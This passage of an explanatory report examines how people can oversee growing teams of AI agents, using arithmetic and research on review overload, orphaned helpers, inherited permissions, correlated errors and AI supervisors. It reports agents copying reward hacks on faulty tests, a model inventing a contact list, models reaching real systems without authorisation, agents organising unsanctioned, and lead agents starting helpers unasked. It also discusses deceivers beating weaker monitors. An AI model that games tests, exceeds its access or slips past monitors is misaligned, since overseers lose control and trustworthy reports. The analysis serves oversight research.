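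The lead agent's prompt to a helper partly replaces the hiring request. It describes the task but may not explain why the lead agent needed help, or why it started six helpers rather than two. Suppose a lead agent can't get a program to pass one of its tests and starts six helpers without asking. The overseer may hear nothing until the program passes, whereas a request might have led them to look at the test and see that it was wrong.

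The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, has the fullest catalogue of what can go wrong after that. It draws on published research and interviews with companies. In mid-2026 few of those companies were deliberately connecting agents to each other, and the main exception was coding tools that start helper agents. Data on failures were also scarce, because companies find most of them internally and rarely publish them. Some entries in the catalogue therefore rest on experiments, and others on reasoning about how such systems work.

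### More work than the reviewer agreed to

Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each piece of work and can check 48 in an eight-hour day. Eight agents produce five pieces each a day, or 40 in all. Then the lead agent doubles the team to 16, and the daily total rises to 80. The reviewer can either let 32 pieces pile up every day or cut each review to six minutes.

A company about to hire eight more people could anticipate the extra review work and find a second reviewer. When a lead agent decides how many helpers to start, the reviewer's workload depends on a decision that the reviewer didn't make and may not know about. The workload may also rise just when the work needs closer checking, since a lead agent is likely to start more helpers when a job is going badly.

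Oversight saturation is hard to notice from the company's records. If the reviewer speeds up, the records still show that a person approved all 80 pieces. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through. They expect automation bias and approval fatigue to make review reflexive.

Their evidence comes from general research on people and automation, such as Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), not from measurements of agent teams. The permission study described earlier, in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is closer to this situation, but each tester worked in one session at a time. We can still only guess how quickly review gets worse when the number of agents rises without warning.

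### Helpers that nobody stops

A lead agent starts a helper to watch a supplier's prices and update the prices on the company's website. A month later the project ends and the overseer stops the lead agent. Unless the harness passes the stop order on to the helper, it keeps changing prices, and no agent is left to receive its reports.

To be sure that every agent has stopped, the overseer needs a complete list of the agents that were started. A company already has such a list of its employees in its hiring and payroll records, and an employee whose manager leaves will soon ask who the new manager is. Nothing prompts a helper agent to do the same when the agent that started it stops, and the helper's cost may be a small part of a bill that covers hundreds of others.

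This part of the Australian report is analysis based on a 2023 paper about good practice, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, and Reid and colleagues describe no observed case. The nearest documented case is in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. In response to some routine requests, the agents started background processes with nothing to end them. These were simple scripts, not agents, but they too kept running after the task was over.

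The problem comes from how a system handles delegation and can occur with a single helper. In *L3M* (2026), a system whose rules can be checked mathematically, retiring an agent also retires every helper below it.

### Permissions that nobody granted

Somebody usually decides which systems a new employee may use. Helper agents often get access without such a decision. *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for building agents from small models, lists a default setting that gives every helper its parent's tools. Claude Code's helpers, as described earlier, inherit the main session's more permissive modes.

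Suppose an agent that can delete customer records has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting some by mistake each day. If only the three agents that need this access have it, the chance of at least one mistaken deletion is about 0.3% a day. If 100 helpers inherit it and make their mistakes independently, the chance is about 9.5%. A person who had to approve each agent's access would probably have asked why the other 97 needed it.

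Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the right to give it. If agents can start other agents, the first one may also be able to create a helper that has the permission it lacks.

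Withdrawing a permission can be as hard as limiting it. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the agent had split the negotiation among ten helpers, the correction would have had to reach all ten.

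### Who was responsible?

Another of their invented examples shows how a mistake can occur without any one agent being clearly responsible. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot accurately passes the request to a booking agent, but neither the contractor nor the chatbot has specified the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office, as most are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

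The contractor, the chatbot and the booking agent each did something reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from a combination of actions, none of them decisive. Tracing can also fail because the records are incomplete, or complete but too long for anyone to find the step that mattered. Even when an investigator identifies the agent at fault, it may have been using an account that several people share, so nobody can tell whose authority it acted on.

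Good experimental evidence shows that the decisive step in a failure is hard to find. *BLADE* (2026) compared eight automated methods of tracing failures in teams of agents. The best one identified the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%, averaged over five sets of failures. An overseer relying on it would blame the wrong agent about a third of the time. These failures all had known correct answers, so failures with causes spread across many agents or steps would presumably be harder to trace.

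*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that identifying the step where the decisive mistake happened was harder than identifying the agent responsible, for every method it compared. It notes that longer records usually make the cause more ambiguous, because the mistake is further from the point where the failure shows.

Failures often start early in the work. In a study by Barrak (2025) that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier mistakes. When a lead agent also decides the headcount, the same agent sets the plan and the staffing at the same time. An investigator may find no record of why a particular helper was created.

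The overseer remains answerable for a failure even if nobody finds its cause, but without knowing the cause, they can't be confident of preventing another.

### The same mistake many times over

Companies often ask a second person to check important work because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time, all three will miss it in one of every 1,000 cases. If the three always miss the same errors, they will all miss it in 100 of those 1,000 cases, and the second and third reviews will catch nothing that the first missed.

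Agents are somewhere between these extremes. Reid and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more often than these different models did.

Anthropic has seen agents behave alike in its own experiments. When it asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different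 histories and come from different companies.

This changes the deletion example, because 100 identical helpers that share a misunderstanding won't spread their mistakes evenly over the year. The company may have months without trouble and then lose records in dozens of places in one afternoon. If a lead agent adds more helpers of its own type, more records can be lost at once. Using some of those helpers as checkers also helps less than it seems to, because they may share the same misunderstanding.

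Different models can also end up making the same mistake, because agents tend to treat what they find in shared files as true. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

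### How cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents also copy each other's misconduct. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

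Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score.

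Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because these teams filled the record with their own work. A problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too, whether or not they see the first cheat. In a later experiment, Vaid decided what each record contained, and a single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model. The 44% baseline was mostly due to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in a team with an empty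 record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission and that the record also shows them how to cheat. The second explanation fits the copying of rejected cheats, since every correct program failed the faulty test and the cheat showed how to pass it.

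To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid set up one agent to cheat and 64 to submit honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

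Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. An honest agent could warn a person, but an overseer can't rely on that. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents organised themselves without authorisation and none alerted the company, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

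The results may not apply to every model or every kind of work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

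Cheating also became less common when agents started afresh. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

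### Why growth makes the spread worse

Being in a large team did not in itself make an agent more likely to cheat. With an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. But a larger team has more agents who could be the first to cheat. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will is 25% in a team of four and 77% in a team of 20.

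A larger team also has more agents who can copy the first cheat. If everyone reads the shared record and 94% copy what they see, one accepted cheat leads to about four more in a team of five and about 240 more in a team of 256. A shared record like the one that let 1,000 agents work on Fermat's Last Theorem spreads cheats as efficiently as valid work, unless a checker as strict as Lean screens the entries.

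In a team of fixed size, cheating spreads more slowly once few honest agents are left to influence, but a growing team keeps adding honest agents. Each new helper starts without the habit, as the agents with a clean record did, but it can pick up the cheat on its first task if it reads the old record. Cheating may even encourage growth, because a lead agent that judges progress by whether tests pass will see its helpers succeeding and may start more of them on similar work.

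Vaid chose the size of every team in the study and didn't test teams that were adding members. How fast a cheat would spread in such a team is unknown, but there is no obvious reason new members would slow it down if they all read the same record.

### Size or delegation?

Some of these failures would happen in any large team, even if a person had chosen every agent. Others can happen with a single helper. The table compares two teams, one of 100 agents that a person chose and set up, and one of three helpers that a lead agent started by itself.

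| Failure | 100 agents, chosen by a person | Three helpers, started by a lead agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Too much to review | Likely, but the person can plan for it | Unlikely unless the number keeps rising |
| Helpers left running | Possible, but the person has a list | Possible, and there may be no list |
| Unapproved permissions | Avoidable if the person sets them | Likely where helpers inherit them |
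| Untraceable responsibility | Likely | Less likely, but nobody may know why a helper exists |
| Shared mistakes | Likely, with many copies | Likely, with few copies |
| Spread of cheating | Many agents can copy it | Few agents can copy it |

The evidence is much stronger for the effects of size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups in which agents met in pairs, each picked one of two words, and both scored points if the words matched. It based the simulated agents' choices on probabilities measured in real models. Small groups could settle on either word, but larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size they always did. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

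A test of one AI agent, or of a few, may not predict what a larger group will do. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500. They concluded that larger groups are at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on a view that their members wouldn't have chosen individually. With one pair of words, for example, a single agent running Meta's Llama model preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended towards the second. But choosing between two words is very different from running a company's accounts.

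Letting agents decide their own headcount makes them harder to test. Reid and colleagues argue that a company has to test a team of agents as a whole, in the arrangement it will use, because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. If a person sets the headcount at 15, the company can test a team of 15. If a lead agent may start anywhere from one to 20 helpers, there are at least 20 arrangements to test, and more if the helpers can have different roles. The company will probably test only a few, and the lead agent may then choose one that nobody tested.

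The evidence for failures caused by delegation itself comes mainly from how the products work and from comparison with human organisations. The experiments on size all fixed the number of agents in advance, so they can't show how much worse oversight gets when a lead agent picks the number. But some of these failures follow directly from the products' settings. A limit of three helpers would keep the review load small and leave few agents to copy one that cheats, but one of the three could still inherit access to the payroll or keep running after the lead agent had stopped.

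## Can AI supervisors extend one person's reach?

The overseers in the examples so far did all the checking themselves. The head of a large company checks very little, because employees settle ordinary matters and supervisors settle most of the rest, so only a few unusual cases reach the top. AI agents can supervise other agents in the same way. One person might then be able to be responsible for thousands of agents, as long as the AI supervisors notice the mistakes that matter and the right cases reach that person.

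### Passing up the unusual cases

Managers call this arrangement management by exception. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explained why firms adopt it. Finding out who can solve a problem usually takes time, so it is more efficient for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest to someone who has learned the harder ones. If everyone could easily tell who could solve each problem, workers could send it straight to the right specialist. An insurance clerk, for example, learns to handle burst pipes and stolen bicycles but passes a claim for a collapsed tunnel to a superior. Teaching every clerk about tunnels would waste effort, because most will never see such a claim.

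Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, reviewed the later research and found that the still-young evidence had confirmed many of the theory's main predictions. That evidence comes from firms staffed by people. The reason for having layers applies only partly to agents, because copies of one model all know the same things about tunnels. An AI supervisor that runs the same model as its workers needs more context, computing time or authority than they have to settle a case they couldn't.

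Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day and escalate one in 1,000. The overseer gets 100 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves nearly five minutes for each. With 10,000 agents, the overseer gets 1,000 cases and has 29 seconds for each. To keep the overseer at 100 cases, the escalation rate would have to fall in proportion to the rise in headcount, in this case to one decision in 10,000.

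AI supervisors can reduce the number of cases that reach the person. If the 10,000 agents send their 1,000 cases to AI supervisors, and the supervisors settle nine out of ten, 100 cases reach the person. A second layer that also settles nine out of ten would allow 100,000 agents. In theory, each layer lets the headcount grow tenfold without taking more of the person's time.

The escalation rate can fall because the agents have become better at their work and fewer cases need a person, or because they are settling cases they should have passed on. The queue gets shorter either way, so an overseer who sees only the queue can't tell which has happened.

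The number of cases that need a person may also grow with the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents make 100,000 decisions a day, and 20 of those need a person. The agents escalate 18 of the 20, along with 82 they could have settled themselves, and the overseer never hears about the other two. With ten times as many agents and the same rates, they would escalate 1,000 cases a day, of which 180 need a person. Layers of AI supervisors can filter out many of the 820 unnecessary cases, but even a perfect supervisor would leave the overseer with 180 cases a day and time for only 100.

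Agents that don't know they are stuck won't escalate, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from management theory, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A model trained to refuse only plainly harmful requests has a wide zone, so an ambiguous instruction can pass down a chain of agents without any agent asking what it means. They want agents to recognise when a permissible request is unclear enough to question. Agents that did so would escalate more of the right cases, but they would also lengthen the queue.

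A company can instead write rules about what to escalate, such as every payment above $10,000 or every action that nobody can undo. These rules work even if the agent is confident. But they don't adjust for the overseer's workload, and 10,000 agents will presumably make more large payments than 1,000. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing agents means allocating attention, whereas overseeing conventional software mainly means giving commands. In this example, somebody has to decide which 80 of the 180 cases no person will judge.

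### Inspecting a random sample

To find the cases that agents should have escalated, an overseer can inspect a random sample of the decisions they settled themselves. Sixty inspections of eight minutes each fill a working day. If a share *p* of the decisions is faulty, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Chance that 60 inspections include one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
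| :- | :- | :- |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 30,000 |

The size of the workforce doesn't appear in the formula, so sampling finds common faults as easily among 100,000 agents as among 100.

For rare faults, the chance of detection also stays the same as the workforce grows, but the damage increases. If 0.01% of decisions are faulty, an overseer who inspects 60 a day will take an average of about 167 working days to find the first one. By then, 1,000 agents will have made about 1,670 faulty decisions and 10,000 agents about 16,700. A company can tolerate that many misspelt names, but it needs another way to find faults if each one is a payment to the wrong account.

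Inspecting the riskiest decisions helps. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's 100,000 decisions involve payments or deletions, and that eight of the ten faulty decisions are among them. A random sample of 60 decisions from that group has nearly a 40% chance of including a faulty one, compared with 0.6% for a sample of 60 from all 100,000. But somebody has to know in advance where the serious faults are likely to be, and a fault of a kind nobody expected may be among the other 99,000.

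The formula also assumes that the overseer recognises every fault they see. In the permission study described earlier, only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If an inspector recognised faults at the same rate, the chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of the work in 60 inspections would fall from 95% to about 34%. An inspector who is looking for faults should do better than someone focused on a coding task, but would also tire over eight hours of inspection.

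### Letting AI read everything

An AI reviewer can read every item, so a rare fault need not be missed just because nobody looked at it. Anthropic has tried this on a very large scale. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

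Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its agentic search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

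If each incident took up one transcript, a person who read 60 of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a one in two million chance of seeing any of the incidents.

It is harder to know what Claude missed. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but a search that misses three serious incidents in ten would still do that about a quarter of the time. The failure in July also shows that an AI reviewer can't check records that never reach it, so an overseer needs a complete list of the agents and their transcripts before any reviewer starts reading. Outside reviewers also depend on the records they get. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report for August and describes itself as relatively lightweight.

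### Reviewers weaker than the agents they check

A company that wants AI to read everything its agents write has a reason to use a cheap model, since the reviewers may have to process nearly as much text as the agents produce. But a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one has done.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with four games in which one language model tries to outwit another that oversees it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

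The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess players have. If the opponent's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, although their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

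Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. The rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Success rates generally fell as the gap widened. The Debate rate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Wargames, the opponent's rating hardly depended on its general ability, so the low success rate is probably largely due to how strongly the game favours the opponent.

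The estimates already allow for intermediate supervisors. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the strongest. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. Whether this helps depends on how hard it is to oversee an equal.

Suppose the whole gap is 400 points of general ability, and each point adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The table gives the chance that every step succeeds, first for a task where the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, then for one where neither has an advantage.

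| Steps | Task that favours the overseer | Task that favours neither |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

On the first task, adding one intermediate supervisor helps a little, but adding more cancels the gain. On the second, each extra layer makes results worse.

The experiments used models from early 2025 or before, and the opponents deceived the overseers because their prompts told them to. Agents at work mostly make honest mistakes, which may be easier to find than deliberate deception. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often a reviewer would catch a bad refund or a broken program. Extra layers help only when checking is easier than getting something past the checker. That finding follows from the arithmetic, so it should hold for later models too.

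A company can close the gap by using equally strong models as reviewers. They would still need good judgement about the work.

### Work that needs judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers reviewed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

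Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared pairs and when it scored one proposal at a time.

A supervisor that agrees with its overseer 60% of the time is not much use as a stand-in. In 100 choices between two plans, it would differ from the overseer about 40 times, compared with about 23 times for another expert and 50 for a coin flip.

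Baig and colleagues found a weakness that could cause trouble in any team where agents review each other's work. When they swapped the order of two proposals, some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. A lead agent that compares two helpers' solutions might therefore favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. Comparing the solutions in both orders can reduce this problem, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

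Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. For pairs of proposals answering the same question, the question drove the models' stated reasons 42% of the time, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A reviewer with the same bias would approve work that closely follows the lead agent's brief even when the brief is wrong. Hiding the brief might help the reviewer judge the work itself, but someone would then have to check separately that the work was what the overseer asked for.

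The task is hard for people too. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, and 17% of their disagreements came from one of them misreading the text. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both scores.

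Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test can't show who was right when a model and a researcher disagreed. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to be the standard for work this hard to verify, even though people often disagree. Agreement with people is also reasonable to measure for a supervisor that acts on a person's behalf. But the researchers' low initial agreement suggests that a difficult case will still be difficult after it is escalated to a human overseer, particularly one who has five minutes for it and nobody to discuss it with.

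AI reviewers may also change the work they review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of one model. Still, if developers train agents on AI graders' judgments, the agents will tend to lose the faults that graders detect and keep the ones that graders rate highly. A similar AI reviewer would then find few problems in the work, even if the human overseer might find many.

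### Mistakes that reviewer and worker share

A second reviewer helps only as far as it notices faults that the first one misses.

Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 5% of faults in some kind of work, and each copy misses 10% of the rest by chance. A single reviewer then misses 14.5% of the faults. A company that measured this rate and assumed reviewers' mistakes were independent would expect three reviewers to miss almost nothing.

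| Reviewers | Faults missed if mistakes were independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

A second reviewer is worth having, but a third adds little and a fifth adds almost nothing. Copies of the same AI may pass on every message perfectly, and so avoid the control loss of a human hierarchy, but they may still all miss the same fault.

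The result is worse if the worker runs the same model and checks its own work before handing it over. Out of 100 faults, the worker removes about 85 and leaves the five that no copy can detect, plus nine or ten that it missed by chance. The reviewer then catches only about 59% of what remains, although it would catch 85.5% of faults planted at random. A company that tests its reviewer with planted faults may therefore greatly overestimate the share of real faults it catches.

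These numbers are invented, but researchers have found such blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe what is going on inside another model. They trained oracles from two versions of OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other's. They saw the same pattern in 20 models that each had a secret word.

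The experiment used an artificial fault, a fixation on submarines, and its oracle examined a model's internal workings, whereas a reviewer in an agent team usually reads the finished work. The result still suggests that a reviewer built on a different model would be safer. How much safer is uncertain, because the study of more than 350 models in the previous section found that different models make many of the same mistakes.

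A reviewer that runs the same model can still be useful. Agents make some mistakes because their context is cluttered or because they have spent hours on one approach, and a fresh copy doesn't have these problems. During the first Fermat run, agents caught several false statements by checking each other's plans. But a fresh copy is unlikely to help when it relies on the same wrong brief as the worker, or when the model has learned something false in training.

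### When a program can check the work

The Fermat agents also had Lean, a proof checker that doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Lean rejects a persuasive but invalid argument no matter how many agents accept it. A person could check the theorem's one-line statement as quickly with 1,000 agents as with dozens.

Most work has no such checker, and the reasons differ. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish work that is hard to verify from work that is subjective. Whether a research plan will succeed is a matter of fact, but finding out may take years. How compelling a logo is depends on the client's taste, so more time or a better reviewer won't settle it without asking the client. An AI supervisor could in principle become good at predicting research results, but it can only learn to guess the client's taste, and it needs the client to correct its guesses.

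Many jobs combine the two. Suppose a program can reliably check a share *v* of the agents' decisions and the overseer has to judge all the rest. One person can then oversee

1 / (1 − *v*)

times as many agents as without the program. If the program handles 90% of decisions, the overseer can have ten times as many agents, and if it handles 99%, a hundred times as many. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with the overseer's judgement as the part of the job that nobody can divide up.

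Often, the way to raise *v* is to state a requirement exactly. An online shop can write a program that blocks any refund larger than the purchase price, and the program will apply the same check to every refund. Writing a program that decides whether a customer with a sad story deserves an exception is much harder. If one refund request in 100 includes such a story, and each agent handles 100 requests a day, then 1,000 agents will produce 1,000 of these decisions a day. The shop can leave them to an AI supervisor, but it will then be relying on the AI's judgement in the cases its program couldn't decide.

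## Which limits on growth keep a person in charge?

The online shop could run fewer agents so that a person has time to decide the difficult refunds, instead of leaving 1,000 of them a day to an AI supervisor. To do this, a company can limit the number of agents, their spending, the lead agent's right to start them, or the amount of work waiting for review.

### Four rules for one overseer

Suppose an overseer works 40 hours a week, and a lead agent has enough orders to keep 100 agents busy. Each week, each agent costs $400 to run and needs an hour of the overseer's time. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the rules differ.

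A fixed ceiling of 40 agents is the simplest rule. The harness can enforce it while the overseer is asleep, and it stops a lead agent that keeps starting helpers by mistake. But it makes 60% of the orders wait, including any that a program could have checked without the overseer. The ceiling also stays the same whatever the work is, though one person may be able to oversee far fewer than 40 agents drafting contracts and far more than 40 proving theorems.

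A budget of $16,000 a week also pays for 40 agents, but it mainly limits the company's spending. The lead agent could run all 100 agents from Monday morning and spend the whole budget in under three days, and the overseer would have 100 agents to watch during that time. Nothing would slow the work until the money ran out, when everything would stop, perhaps halfway through an order.

If the overseer has to approve each new agent, somebody knows that it exists and what it is for. At three minutes per request, approving 100 agents takes five hours, which is reasonable if they stay for months. But if the lead agent replaces all 100 every day, it makes 700 requests a week. Reviewing those takes 35 hours, which leaves five hours of a 40-hour week for checking the agents' work. The overseer will probably start approving requests without reading them. A request that arrives at six in the evening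 also waits until nine the next morning, when the agent could have started in seconds. To save time, the overseer can approve a role instead, such as up to ten agents that can read the code but not change it, with the approval ending on Friday. The lead agent then goes back to choosing the number of agents, but only up to ten.

The last option is to let the headcount grow only as far as the overseer can review the work. As in the growth model, the limit is the overseer's hours divided by *r*, the hours of review that each agent needs. An overseer with 40 hours can review 40 agents at an hour each, or 400 at six minutes each. If the agents already running need 30 of those hours, the harness will start at most ten more that need an hour each. A second trained overseer doubles the limit.

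The table shows how many agents each rule allows for a whole week as circumstances change. An agent that works twice as fast uses twice as many tokens and needs twice as much review.

| Rule | Normal week | Token price halves | Agents work twice as fast | Overseer away |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed ceiling | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Budget of $16,000 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Approval of each agent | up to 100 | up to 100 | up to 100 | existing agents only |
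| One hour of review per agent | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Only the review rule keeps the agents' work within the overseer's time in every column. But it depends entirely on *r*, and a manager under pressure can cut *r* from an hour to six minutes and run ten times as many agents without breaking the rule. Suppose each agent makes one serious mistake a week, and the overseer catches 90% of them with an hour per agent but only 30% with six minutes. The overseer would miss four mistakes a week with 40 agents at an hour each, and 280 with 400 agents at six minutes each.

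The company could make this worse by calculating *r* from how fast the overseer has been approving work, because careless reviewing would then raise the limit. It needs a separate measure of whether the reviews find mistakes. It should also leave the overseer some slack, because operators in the drone studies described earlier did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Capping the overseer's busy time at 70% would reduce the limits to 28 and 280 agents.

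A company can limit how fast the headcount rises as well as how high it goes. Reid and colleagues suggest testing a team in a closed environment with few agents, then making the test more complex as trust in the controls grows. A company that starts with five agents and doubles the number after each successful week reaches 40 in three weeks and passes 400 in seven. Growing in stages gives reviewers time to learn how the agents fail, much as Penrose's managers needed time to get used to new colleagues.

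### Remedies for teams that outgrow their reviewers

Reid and colleagues describe a more detailed version of the review rule. A company decides how much work a reviewer can check in a given period, with a separate figure for each level of risk. It then tracks how long requests wait, how long the reviewer spends on each, how often the reviewer overrules an agent, and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. If the load exceeds the threshold, the system has to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

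In the earlier example, a reviewer can check 48 pieces of work a day, and the lead agent doubles the team to 16 agents, each producing five pieces a day. With a threshold of 48, the system would pause seven agents and let the other nine run, which it can do within seconds. Adding a reviewer takes much longer, because somebody has to teach the new person what good work looks like.

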